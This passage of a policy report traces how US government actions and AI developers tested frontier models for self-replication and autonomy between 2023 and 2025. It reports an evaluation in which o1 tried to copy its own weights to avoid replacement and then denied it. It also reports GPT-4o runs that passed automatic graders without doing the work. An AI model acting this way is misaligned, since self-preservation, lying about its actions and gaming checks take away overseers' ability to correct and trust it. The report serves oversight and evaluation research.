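The order applied to "dual-use foundation models". According to the definition in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a model of this kind:

- learns from broad data, generally by self-supervision (training in which the data supply the right answers, as when a model predicts the next word of a text)
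- has at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts
- works in a wide range of contexts
- performs very well, or would after easy modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety

The definition's three examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The July 2023 commitments contained nothing like the third example.

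The order does not specify who would be evading control. A model that hid its traces on a server while copying itself would fit the wording, and one that helped a criminal hide from investigators might too. "Human control" suggests that the model is the one escaping, since it would be an odd phrase for police supervision of a person, but "permitting" suggests that someone else is using the model as a tool. The example also requires deception or obfuscation, so it does not describe a model that copies itself openly, faster than anyone can shut the copies down. Such a model could still meet the definition, because the three tasks are only examples.

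A model with the underlying ability was covered regardless of its safeguards, even if the company had trained it to refuse dangerous requests.

### What developers had to report

Section 4.2 of the order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring information from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. The companies had to describe their training activities and plans, who held the models' weights, how the weights were protected, and how the models performed in red-teaming. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency within the department, had 270 days to write guidance on red-teaming. Until that guidance was ready, companies had to report the results of any tests on four subjects named in the order.

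The four subjects closely follow the list in the commitments:

| Commitments, July 2023 | Executive order, October 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as lower barriers to weapons | Lower barriers to biological weapons for non-state actors | Chemical and radiological risks dropped; non-state actors specified |
| Cyber capabilities, such as finding, exploiting or operationally using vulnerabilities | Discovery of software vulnerabilities and development of exploits | Operational use dropped, along with the caveat about defensive uses |
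| System interaction and tool use, including control of physical systems | Use of software or tools "to influence real or virtual events" | Reworded |
| Capacity of models to copy themselves | Possibility for self-replication or propagation | "Propagation" added |
| Societal risks, such as bias and discrimination | None | Dropped from the list, though the order dealt with discrimination elsewhere |

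The remaining subjects appear in the same sequence as in the July text, so the drafters almost certainly worked from it. "Propagation" suggests spreading across many machines, as a computer worm does, whereas a model could replicate just once inside a laboratory. The new phrase also no longer mentions "models", which makes it easier to include an agent built from a model and other software. But the order did not define self-replication any better, so a company still could not learn from it what to test or what result should cause concern.

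The order also did not require a company to run a test. It covered "any red-team testing that the company has conducted", so a company that had never tested for self-replication had nothing to report on it. Signatories of the voluntary commitments had promised to give the subject significant attention, and the order entitled the government to see the results of any tests they ran on it. Only the reporting requirement was legally binding, and a bad result did not oblige a company to delay or change a model.

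The July commitments tied red-teaming to major public releases. The order went well beyond this by covering any finished model that met its conditions, including one that a company used only internally.

No agency was assigned to develop tests for self-replication. The order directed NIST to create benchmarks for harmful capabilities, with a focus on cybersecurity and biosecurity. It required the Energy Department to build tools for evaluating nuclear, biological, chemical, infrastructure and other threats. The government could therefore receive a company's results on self-replication without having staff whose job was to judge them.

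### The computing threshold

The order based its reporting duty on computing power because a company can estimate before training how much it will use, but cannot be sure whether the model will be dangerous. Until the Commerce Department set other conditions, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations), or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. It also applied to owners of very large computing clusters, those theoretically capable of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster at that minimum would take about 12 days to perform 10²⁶ operations at full speed, and considerably longer in practice.

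In September 2024 the department judged in the Federal Register (2024) that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". Companies planning larger models still had to report their plans, but the order required red-teaming results only for models that already existed. So for much of the time the order was in force, companies may have had no finished model whose self-replication results they had to report.

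The 10²⁶ threshold was easy to apply and captured the companies most likely to produce new dangerous abilities. Like the scope rules in the commitments, however, it could miss a capable smaller model that would be better at self-replicating because it needs less hardware and is easier to move. The Commerce Department could revise the threshold, but its proposed rule left it unchanged.

### Mandatory reports, kept secret

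The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president obtain information from companies to assess whether American industry can support national defence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used this power on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, to send a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models.

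BIS confirmed in the Federal Register that it had collected information from companies through the survey, but it did not name them or summarise their answers. The Defense Production Act prohibits publication of such answers unless the president determines that withholding them is contrary to the national defence. The public record does not show whether any company described a test for self-replication or what such a test found. The commitments called for companies to publish their evaluations but were unenforceable, while the order could compel disclosure only to the government.

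BIS published a proposed rule on 11 September 2024 to make the reporting regular. A company would notify the bureau every quarter if it was carrying out a training run above the threshold or planned to within six months. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and that answering would take them about 5,000 hours a year in total.

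The proposal's introductory explanation repeated the order's list, including "the possibility for self-replication or propagation", but its binding text did not. The binding text required questions on "relevant AI red-team testing" and on other matters of safety, reliability or national security, and left the details to BIS. BIS could have asked about self-replication under either heading, but a later official could have stopped asking without changing the rule. The binding text did keep the definition of a dual-use foundation model, with its example about evading human control.

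The explanation mentioned self-replication in a paragraph about foreign adversaries and non-state actors using models to threaten national defence, and the announcement by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) likewise emphasised misuse by such groups. A separate paragraph warned that military products containing AI might behave unpredictably and cause "dangerous accidents", but it did not connect this to a model copying itself. The choice of law probably explains some of this emphasis. BIS had to justify its questions as a way of keeping the defence industry well supplied, and a concern about hostile users fit that purpose more naturally than one about a model escaping from its developer.

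The comment period ended on 11 October 2024. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, still listed the rule as unfinished in mid-November. BIS had not issued a final version when Biden left office.

### Guidance about misuse

In July 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a new body within NIST, published a draft of the guidance meant to replace the order's temporary list. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1) cites the order's red-teaming instruction as its basis. It does not name self-replication or autonomy as a risk.

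The omission follows from the draft's scope, which is limited to deliberate misuse. An endnote excludes accidental harms to public safety. The draft advises developers to begin by writing "threat profiles", each of which combines a dangerous capability, a person or group who might use it, and the malicious task they might accomplish. A profile could cover a criminal who tells a model to keep spreading, although the draft does not give this example. Because every profile requires a malicious user, none could cover a model that copies itself without instructions.

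The draft also changed the meaning of the order's example about human control. A footnote quotes the original definition in full, but the introduction shortens the example to the risk that models will "aid deception and obfuscation". This wording describes a model helping somebody else to deceive, and it omits control and oversight. The second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), dropped even the shortened example from its introduction. It still excluded accidental harms, and it added separate appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber misuse, but none on autonomy.

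There were reasons to start with misuse. The government already had experts on weapons and hacking, and both drafts referred developers to other NIST documents for risks outside their scope. Some of the advice would also help a company that wanted to test for self-replication. The first draft recommends breaking complex tasks into pieces to compensate for a red team's limited time and skill, an approach that resembles how ARC had tested for replication. It also recommends protecting against the removal of large amounts of data, such as model weights. The institute evidently knew of research on autonomy, because an endnote cites METR's guide to autonomy evaluations, but only to show how people can improve a model after release.

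Under the order, the list that named self-replication applied only until NIST issued its guidance, after which companies would report tests based on that guidance. If NIST had finalised its narrow misuse document and written nothing else on self-replication, developers would have lost their only explicit instruction to report on it. NIST had not finalised the document by January 2025, so the temporary list lasted as long as the order.

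### Autonomy in the October 2024 memorandum

On 24 October 2024 Biden issued a National Security Memorandum on AI, which brought autonomy into the government's own testing plans. It directs the Commerce Department, through the institute, to build a lasting programme for testing frontier models before release (White House, 2024). The risks to assess include cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy". The commitments had not used the word "autonomy", and the nearest equivalent in the executive order was the example about human control.

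As a first assignment, the memorandum also gave the institute 180 days to seek to test at least two frontier models before their release, if companies cooperated. The institute had to examine whether the models could aid cyberattacks, speed up work on biological or chemical weapons, "autonomously carry out malicious behavior", or automate the development and deployment of other models with such abilities. The assignment does not mention self-replication. The last item comes closest, although it concerns other models rather than copies of the one under test. A model that can install another model on a server has one of the skills it would need to install itself. ARC had used a similar server task in its test of GPT-4.

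"Malicious behavior" could mean a model autonomously carrying out a criminal's plan or a model acting against everyone's wishes. Other passages suggest that the drafters were concerned about more than criminals. The unofficial copy in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024) states that harm could occur "even without malicious intent" if systems lacked sufficient protections, and the section on testing refers to both deliberate misuse and accidents. These passages are broader than the institute's draft guidance, but they do not clearly instruct anyone to test for loss of control.

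Autonomy also received less support than the other subjects. The memorandum required the institute to issue guidance on measuring biological, chemical and cyber capabilities, but not autonomy. It assigned classified cyber testing to the National Security Agency and classified nuclear and radiological testing to the Energy Department, and called for a plan for classified chemical and biological tests. The institute had to rely on voluntary access and its own methods to test autonomy. Its 180 days would end in April 2025, three months into the next president's term.

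### What the US and UK institutes tested

In their first published joint test, the US and UK AI safety institutes examined an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024. The test therefore took place before the memorandum. The institutes covered four areas: biology, cyber capabilities, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Neither self-replication nor autonomy was a separate area.

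The testers did have the model work autonomously on some tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing software. They ran it in a loop much like the one ARC had built for GPT-4, inside an isolated computing environment. Both skills would help a model replicate, but strong scores on them would not show that it could complete the whole process. The American tests of AI development used MLAgentBench, a public set of machine-learning research tasks that is more relevant to self-improvement than to self-replication.

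The institutes called the work a "partial assessment" and said they had access to the model for only a limited period. They also spent much less on each task than a person doing it by hand would have cost, so the results could understate what the model might achieve with more time and attempts. These limits would also affect tests for self-replication, probably to a greater degree, because a model has to complete a long chain of different steps to replicate itself.

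NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes a second joint test, of the model OpenAI released on 5 December 2024. The test covered cyber capabilities, biology, and software and AI development. Six weeks after the memorandum named system autonomy, the institutes had still not made it a separate category in their published tests. That is a short time to build new tests, so the gap is weak evidence of a lack of interest. The UK AI Safety Institute listed "autonomous capabilities" among the risks it evaluated, and it may have run relevant tests that it did not publish.

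The two institutes also worked with Singapore's on a pilot test of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in October and November 2024. NIST described it as a way to learn how to run tests jointly. The teams used standard benchmarks of mathematics, question answering and performance in fourteen languages, none of which involves replication or autonomous action.

### The end of the reporting duty

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. NIST's *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* now contains little more than a notice of the revocation. The revocation ended the Commerce Department's instruction to collect red-teaming results, and the list that named self-replication lost its force. BIS had never finalised its rule, so no separate regulation required the quarterly reports.

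Revoking the order did not change the Defense Production Act, which BIS had also cited as authority for the proposed rule. A president could use the Act again to demand similar information without a new law. The Act's confidentiality provisions also remained in force, so the revocation did not make the companies' answers to the January 2024 survey public.

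## What the signatories published, July 2023 to December 2024

Because the government kept the answers to its survey confidential, outsiders had to rely on what the companies published. Of the seven original signatories, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published tests of self-replication or closely related abilities before the end of 2024. All three reported that their models fell well short, but they tested different things and measured failure differently. The main reports from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Inflection focused on other risks.

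### Anthropic's threshold for replication

Two months after the White House announcement, Anthropic tied safety requirements to a replication test. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), which took effect on 19 September, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use. Higher levels required tighter security and stronger safeguards. Anthropic put its current model, Claude 2, at ASL-2, the level for models with early signs of dangerous abilities but no real capacity to cause a catastrophe. It named two sources of catastrophic risk, misuse and "autonomy and replication", and wrote that autonomous systems could be dangerous even if nobody meant to misuse them, a reason for testing self-replication that the July commitments had not given.

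A model could reach ASL-3 through either source of risk. For autonomy, it had to show "early signs of autonomous self-replication ability", which Anthropic defined by the score on a set of tasks. The policy gave five example tasks, each of which should take a skilled human two to eight hours. They were breaking into a weakly protected service, imitating an online service to collect its customers' credentials, changing open-source web software, retraining an open-source model to misbehave on cue, and building a program that would spread a language-model agent across a closed test network.

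Only the network task involved copying, and each copy would have called Anthropic's model remotely, so the weights would not have moved. The task shared this limitation with ARC's test of GPT-4 because ARC's evaluations team advised Anthropic on the tasks.

A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and it crossed the threshold if it passed at least half of the tasks. With five tasks, three successes in 50 attempts could be enough. Anthropic chose such a low threshold because it thought a model with a 10% success rate could probably be improved quickly. Elsewhere, the policy describes the threshold as a 50% "aggregate success rate", which sounds far stricter.

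Ten attempts are also too few to find a rare success reliably. A model with a true success rate of 10% has about a 35% chance of failing all ten independent attempts (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), so the test would often miss the ability that the rule was meant to catch.

The rest of the procedure was demanding by the standards of 2023, and the July commitments required none of it. Anthropic allowed about $1,000 of computing per attempt, roughly the cost of an expert's working day. It planned to train the model in general computer use, stop it from refusing the tasks, and have a person read the transcripts to check whether it had failed for a trivial reason. It would repeat the tests every three months and whenever "effective compute", a measure of training effort that also counts better methods, had grown fourfold. If a model crossed the threshold before the ASL-3 security measures were ready, Anthropic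 would pause training.

The definition equated a model's ability with its test score, so if testers failed to draw out what a model could do, the policy would class the model as unable to do it. Anthropic partly addressed this problem by promising to stop offering a model to new customers if the model later proved able to pass.

A failed safety test would trigger measures meant mainly to prevent theft of the model. Anthropic thought an ASL-3 model would be unlikely to survive on its own or to get past even simple security around its own weights. The ASL-3 security rules were therefore meant to make it unlikely that criminals could steal the model, and expensive for states to do so. Anthropic covered models that could replicate and avoid shutdown indefinitely only in a tentative sketch of ASL-4.

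Biology was less developed than replication in this first version. Anthropic called biological weapons its first area of effort on misuse, but the appendix on misuse contains no tasks or pass marks, only a plan to work out the threats, then the relevant abilities, then the tests. Anthropic did not publish its first work in this area, but said it would try to share what was useful and safe with relevant parties, such as others making similar deployment decisions. The July commitments, by contrast, described weapons risks fairly clearly but mentioned self-replication without defining it.

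### Replication and biology in the Claude 3 model card

Anthropic first ran the full procedure on Claude 3 Opus, which it released in March 2024. The *Claude 3 Model Card* has separate passages on replication, biology and cyber, so it is useful for comparing how thoroughly one signatory treated each subject. For all three, Anthropic tested a version of Opus that refused fewer requests, in several rounds as training progressed.

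| | Replication | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Method | The model attempts five tasks alone, with tools, in purpose-built computing environments | The model answers sets of questions, and people answer questions with and without its help |
| Baseline | None reported | People using Google, and the scores of an older model, Claude 2.1 |
| Warning threshold | At least half the tasks passed, with a success rate of at least 10% on each | Accuracy more than 25% higher for people below expert level, or a 25% jump over Claude 2.1 on either of two question sets |
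| Result | Failed at least three of the five tasks | Below the thresholds, with a minor gain in people's accuracy and some time saved |
| Missing numbers | Success rate and number of attempts for each task | Number of participants, size of the gain and scores on the question sets |

Anthropic did not always run the full replication tasks. It sometimes began with an easier version, reasoning that a model that failed it would also fail the full task, and it sometimes stopped before ten attempts when Opus was making no progress. This saves money and is reasonable for ruling out a strong ability, but it makes the result less useful as a measurement because nobody can later compare a new model's success rate with Opus's.

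Opus made partial progress. It passed a simplified version of the imitation-service task, in which it did not have to register a web address or set up the service there. It also installed an open-source model and retrained a smaller model on data it had generated, but it could not fix the faults that arose when training the full-size model on several processors at once. Anthropic attributed most failures to invented facts, poor debugging, simple mistakes, and a lack of persistence and creativity.

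Anthropic described Opus as "clearly below" the threshold. The published count could mean two passes, one short of the threshold, although the card reports a pass only on the simplified task. Anthropic was probably right, but readers can't confirm from the published results that Opus was clearly below the threshold.

The biology trial is better designed than the replication tests, mainly because it had a control group. People who used Opus without safeguards answered harmful biological questions faster and slightly more accurately than people who had only an internet search. For people who used it with safeguards, neither speed nor accuracy changed. The trial therefore measured how much the model added to an internet search and whether the company's safeguards removed that advantage. The replication tests measured neither. Opus with its ordinary refusals might have declined most of the five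 tasks, which would matter a good deal if the concern is a criminal customer but much less if it is a model acting on its own.

The biology numbers, however, are hardly more complete. Anthropic described the gain in accuracy only as "minor". The threshold is also unclear, since a 25% jump from a score of 40% could mean 50% or 65%. Opus did worse than Claude 2.1 on some experimental questions about biological design, so Anthropic suspected that it had not drawn out everything the model could do. Anthropic made a similar admission about replication, and wrote that the results as a whole did not rule out the risk.

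On cyber, the model had to succeed at least once in five attempts in two of six categories of expert tasks, and security researchers had to judge that its work showed real insight. Opus scored 30% on one vulnerability-discovery task, but only with substantial hints, and the advisers were not concerned after reading the transcripts. The biology passage also mentions expert consultants who agreed with the conclusion. The replication passage mentions no outside specialist, which is consistent with the shortage of such specialists at the time.

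### From replication tasks to coding tests

Anthropic's next reports in 2024 still covered autonomy but described no replication tasks. The *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*, from June, explains that the model's training had not used enough additional effective compute to require the full procedure. Anthropic tested the model anyway, citing the White House commitments as one reason it tests before any major release. For autonomy, it measured whether the model could write code that passed a set of software tests. The UK AI Safety Institute tested a near-final version before release, and METR conducted what Anthropic called an initial exploration of abilities relevant to autonomy.

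Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not exceed its thresholds for CBRN, cyber or autonomy. The company published neither the thresholds nor the scores for any of the three. The closest available figure comes from an internal coding evaluation that Anthropic described as similar to its autonomy test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64% of those problems, compared with 38% for Claude 3 Opus.

In October 2024, Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet put the figure at 78%. The model could also operate a computer by looking at the screen and moving the mouse. Anthropic concluded that this did not change the risk, because computer use did not seem essential to the software engineering that its autonomy tests measured. That may be true of software engineering, but using websites is clearly relevant to some other parts of replication, such as opening accounts and paying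 for servers.

A coding test can substitute for a replication test only while models do badly on it. A model that cannot fix an ordinary software bug is unlikely to keep copies of itself running. A high score shows very little, because a model that codes well may still be unable to earn money or avoid detection. As scores rose from 38% to 78% in about seven months, the coding test became weaker evidence against replication, and Anthropic did not publish a direct test to replace it.

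By then Anthropic had also changed its policy. AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, a summary of the version of 15 October 2024, lists two abilities that call for ASL-3, developing CBRN weapons and doing research and development autonomously. AI research had replaced replication, which had defined the autonomy threshold 13 months earlier.

### OpenAI's four levels of autonomy

OpenAI had combined the two subjects from the start. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), published on 18 December 2023, tracked cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and "model autonomy", and put autonomous replication and AI research together in the last of these. OpenAI presented the framework as one way of meeting its July commitments. It gave each category four levels of risk, which look like this for autonomy and CBRN:

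| Level | Model autonomy | CBRN |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Takes single actions when told to | Is about as useful as textbooks and search engines |
| Medium | Reliably chains varied actions and acquires resources, or completes well-specified coding tasks | Helps existing experts create a known threat |
| High | Does open-ended machine-learning work that would be a significant step towards self-improvement | Helps people with basic training create a threat, or an expert develop a new one |
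| Critical | Survives and replicates profitably with minimal instruction, escapes with its own weights, or does AI research unaided | Helps anyone create a known threat, helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or carries out the whole process itself |

The CBRN levels mostly tracked how much expertise the user still needed, but the autonomy levels measured different abilities. Medium included renting a server, High concerned research, and replication appeared only at Critical. A model that could rent servers and keep copies of itself running for a few weeks before the money ran out would have gone well beyond the Medium example. It would not have met the definition of High, though, or that of Critical, which excluded a model that was losing money. The framework therefore had no warning level for partial success at replication.

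Under the framework, OpenAI would deploy a model only if its risk was Medium or lower after safeguards, and continue developing it only if the risk was High or lower. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the framework but thought the Critical thresholds, and the High threshold for autonomy, were too high. His criticism is fair for replication, because a company that waits for a model to survive profitably in the wild before applying its strictest rule leaves itself very little room for error in its tests.

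OpenAI also wanted dependable evidence that models at the Critical level would not start such tasks unless explicitly told to. The July commitments contain no similar requirement about a model's propensities. OpenAI gave two reasons for tracking autonomy: autonomy could let people carry out misuse on a large scale and evade attempts to stop them, and a model would need it to take its own weights, improve itself or gain resources.

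OpenAI's framework included a mock scorecard with letters in place of results. Its sample tests for autonomy were buying server space, finding and completing freelance jobs, and breaking through the defences around the model's own weights. OpenAI published its first results eight months later.

### No successes in 100 trials

In August 2024 OpenAI published the *GPT-4o System Card*, which contains the clearest figure on replication that any signatory released in this period. GPT-4o scored 0% on ARA tasks over 100 trials. One task was to load an open-source language model on a rented cloud server and make it available to other programs, much like the server task in ARC's test of GPT-4. Another was an ordinary software engineering task that could be used for fraud. The rest were simpler versions of these tasks that gave hints or covered only part of the work.

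In most trials GPT-4o completed some of the steps, such as logging in to a remote machine, but it spent a long time correcting simple mistakes. A few trials passed the automatic grader, but people who checked them found that the model had not done the work. In one, it had started a web server that looked right from outside but had no language model behind it. Few reports of the time included this kind of detail, which is valuable because it shows how an automatic score can overstate an ability.

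If the 100 trials had been independent attempts at one task, zero successes would put the true success rate below about 3%, at 95% confidence. But the trials were spread over several tasks of differing difficulty, and OpenAI did not publish how many each had, so the upper limit for any single task is higher. The tasks tested skills GPT-4o would need to copy itself, but did not require it to do so. Its failure on them made it very unlikely that it could.

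On the research tasks, GPT-4o solved 95% of the coding problems from OpenAI's job interviews when given 100 tries at each, but it completed none of ten trials on METR's machine-learning engineering tasks. The model was good at short, self-contained problems but could not put many steps together, which replication requires.

OpenAI rated GPT-4o Low on autonomy and CBRN. For biology, it randomly assigned experts and novices to work with the internet, GPT-4o, or a version of GPT-4o that would not refuse dangerous questions. This is a stronger design than tasks without a comparison group. OpenAI put the most work into persuasion, which the July commitments do not mention. Its voice tests included more than 3,800 survey participants and a follow-up a week later. Persuasion was also the only category in which GPT-4o came near Medium.

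METR and Apollo Research, a British organisation that studies deception by AI systems, tested GPT-4o after OpenAI released the text version. METR gave the model 86 long tasks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general computer use, which it had designed as prerequisites for threats such as self-proliferation. It found no significant improvement over GPT-4. Apollo tested whether the model could reason about itself and others, and thought it unlikely that GPT-4o could scheme in a way that led to catastrophe.

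### What outside testers found in o1

Four months later, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. In the *o1 System Card* (2024), OpenAI again rated autonomy Low, but rated both CBRN and persuasion Medium. It listed ten evaluations of chemical and biological threats, including thousands of comparisons by 46 biology experts and a set of 350 virology questions, on which o1 scored 59%. It also recruited 19 scientists with doctorates to provide a human baseline for questions about laboratory procedures.

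The findings closest to self-replication came from Apollo. It gave o1 a goal, told it to pursue the goal strongly, and left it to work through a task on a computer. While working, the model found memos in which its supposed developers described it as misaligned and planned to replace it. In 2% of cases, o1 tried to copy what it took to be its own weights and overwrite the new model. The rate was zero without the instruction to pursue its goal strongly. When Apollo asked o1 about the copying attempts later, it denied them or made up an explanation every time.

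People interpreted this result very differently. Transformer later updated *OpenAI's new model tried to avoid being shut down* to explain that Apollo regarded these as capability evaluations. Apollo wanted to know whether a model could work out that it had to preserve itself to reach its goal, and had built situations in which scheming was the best strategy. The 2% is therefore not an estimate of how often o1 would behave this way for ordinary customers. But nobody had told o1 to copy itself, whereas people assigned the tasks in ARC's and Anthropic's tests.

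Apollo's test also required few of the skills needed for replication. The model did not have to earn money, get past real security or keep a copy running. Apollo thought o1's practical abilities were probably too weak for such behaviour to lead to catastrophe, but noted that it had not designed its tests to answer that question. OpenAI's low autonomy rating is compatible with Apollo's finding, since a model can attempt something it has no realistic chance of completing.

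METR's result casts more doubt on the rating. With a simple controlling program, an earlier version of o1 did worse on METR's tasks than the best public model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. METR then adapted the program, partly by letting the model choose among six options at each step, and o1 performed about as well as people given two hours per task. Even then, METR estimated that around 70% of the failures were probably spurious, for instance because the model misused the tools. METR did not consider the score a good upper limit on what o1 could do, and OpenAI called its own results a lower bound.

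OpenAI ran its own risk tests on what it called a near-final version of o1. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, Mowshowitz complained that the card largely did not test the released model, and that o1 scored so unreasonably low on many of the risk tests that he would not take them seriously. ARC had not tested the released version of GPT-4 either. OpenAI rated o1 Low on autonomy, but in January 2025 o3-mini became its first model to reach Medium, because of its better coding and research engineering, according to OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card*.

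### Google's tests of self-proliferation

Google used Shevlane and colleagues' term, self-proliferation. *Gemini* (2023), its report on the first Gemini models, has one sentence on the subject. Google tested whether agents built on Gemini Pro and Ultra could perform difficult tasks relevant to acquiring resources and improving themselves, and "did not find that the agents were close to succeeding on most such tasks". The report refers to ARC's work for the tasks but includes no scores or threshold, and "most" leaves open whether the agents came close on some.

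The passage on cyber gives more detail but also has no scores. The stronger Gemini models solved various entry-level hacking challenges, but all of them struggled with challenges that needed longer exploration and planning. In a related test of situational awareness, Google gave the models a reason to change the computer system they were running on, and found that they were generally unable to notice the opportunity without hints.

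Google DeepMind published the methods in March 2024 in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong et al.), which covers persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation and self-reasoning. For self-proliferation, the researchers divided tasks into milestones to give agents credit for partial progress. They also estimated how much help an agent would have needed to finish. At a difficult step, a human expert could choose the best of several actions the model proposed, and the researchers measured this help in bits of information. Choosing one action out of four counts as two bits. The fewer bits an agent needs, the closer it is to succeeding alone.

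Counting bits improved on a pass mark because a falling count would show a model getting closer before it succeeded at any task. Under Anthropic's rule and in OpenAI's 0%, a near miss counts the same as a complete failure. Phuong and colleagues found no strong dangerous capabilities in the Gemini 1.0 models but reported early warning signs.

In May 2024 Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework, a policy similar in purpose to Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Its first threshold for autonomy was a model that could acquire resources and use them to run and sustain additional copies of itself on rented hardware. This was closer to the wording of the July 2023 commitment than anything in the other signatories' policies, but it described a much more capable model than "make copies of themselves" requires. The threshold did not last in Google's reports. By July 2025, the risk areas in the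 safety summary of *Gemini 2.5* (2025) were CBRN, cybersecurity, machine-learning research and deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its own aims.

By the end of 2024, the three companies that tested in this area each used a different name and measure for it, partly out of corporate habit and partly because the subject lacked a shared framework. In 2025, *PropensityBench* still had no well-established taxonomy of self-proliferation to draw on, so it built one from the survival strategies of living organisms. For cybersecurity, by contrast, researchers could start from MITRE ATT&CK, an existing catalogue of attackers' techniques.

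### Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Inflection

Meta had the most powerful models of the remaining four. Its paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports two studies of whether Llama 3.1 405B gave people extra help, one on cyberattacks and one on chemical and biological weapons. In the cyberattack study, 62 Meta staff, half of them experts, attempted hacking challenges with and without the model. In the weapons study, pairs of participants wrote plans for a fictitious attack. Meta found no significant benefit from the model in either study. The paper does not report a test of self-replication.

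Meta's closest published test to one of self-replication had Llama 3 work as an autonomous agent through the stages of a simulated ransomware attack. The model could survey a network but was not effective at breaking in. Some of those skills would also help a model to spread, but Meta treated the test as one of cyber misuse.

Because Llama's weights are free to download, a replication test of it, unlike one of Claude or GPT-4o, would mainly have needed to check whether the model could find money and hardware and keep a copy running. Hardware is a serious obstacle for a model of 405 billion parameters. Meta also could not have withdrawn the model if a later test had gone badly, which is a good reason to test before release.

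Microsoft's own models in this period were mostly small. The *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a 3.8-billion-parameter model that can run on a phone. An independent team within Microsoft red-teamed it, and the published safety measures concern harmful content, ungrounded answers and resistance to attempts to bypass its safeguards. Phi-3 was weaker than GPT-4, so the July 2023 commitments did not require Microsoft to test it for self-replication. Microsoft relied on OpenAI's models for its most capable products, and the evidence on those models is in OpenAI's system cards.

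Amazon released its Nova models in December 2024, with a technical report that organised safety around eight dimensions of responsible AI. These include fairness, privacy and security, and "controllability", which means having ways to monitor and steer a system's behaviour. Self-replication is not one of the eight, though controllability is at least related to the worry about models that escape control.

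Inflection had little time to build a publication record. In November 2023 it announced Inflection-2, which fell outside the scope of the July commitments. The announcement mainly gave benchmark results and training details. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Inflection's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, and most of its staff, and Inflection turned to business software.

### The later signatories

Self-replication had little to do with the business of most of the nine companies that joined later. Adobe and Stability were best known for models that generate images, which cannot rent a server or run a program. Palantir mostly built software around other companies' models, and Scale AI mainly supplied data and evaluations. Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Salesforce and Apple did train language models, but many of these were small or built for particular business or consumer uses, and none of the companies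 was competing to build the most capable model of the day. Such a company could reasonably decide that self-replication was not relevant to its models, but it could easily have added a sentence explaining that decision to its red-teaming disclosures.

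## Outside assessments of compliance, 2024 and 2025

The commitments did not provide for anyone to check compliance, so journalists, academics and campaign groups did it themselves. They published four main assessments between July 2024 and October 2025. The one by the news site Transformer is the only one that reports a company's answer on whether it tested for self-replication. Only the academic assessment scored every signatory.

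### One year after the announcement

In July 2024 Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done about each commitment, and all but Inflection replied. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) summarises her article, which reported progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less on sharing information, public reporting and getting outsiders to report flaws. The finding on red-teaming covered the practice as a whole and relied on companies' brief replies, so it doesn't settle whether any of them tested for self-replication. Merve Hickok, who teaches at the University of Michigan School of Information, saw "some good practices" at the time but thought the companies were far from where they should be on governance and protecting rights.

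Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* was also written for the anniversary. In it, Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assessed AI companies for the website AI Lab Watch, said that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could self-replicate. A Meta spokesperson confirmed that the company did not specifically test for this, but said it did assess its models' autonomous cyber capabilities, which could count as a precursor.

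Meta's defence has some merit, because a model that cannot break into a network will not spread like a computer worm. But renting a server requires no hacking, so a cyber test covers only one route to self-replication, and probably not the easiest one for an open model like Llama.

Meta's answer also does not prove that the company broke its promise. It is doubtful whether any of Meta's models fell within the scope of the July 2023 text. Even if one did, the company could argue that its cyber tests amounted to "significant attention". Stein-Perlman similarly thought most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, often weakly, because the language was so vague.

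Transformer published no reply from Microsoft on self-replication. It also quoted Grant Fergusson of EPIC, who said that even when companies claimed to have done comprehensive red-teaming, outsiders did not know the results or exactly what the companies had tested for. His description was fair for most signatories but less so for Anthropic, which had already described its five replication tasks for Claude 3 Opus. Chris Painter of METR told Transformer that voluntary testing would not be enough indefinitely and that "external assessments with teeth" would eventually be necessary.

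### Thirty indicators for sixteen companies

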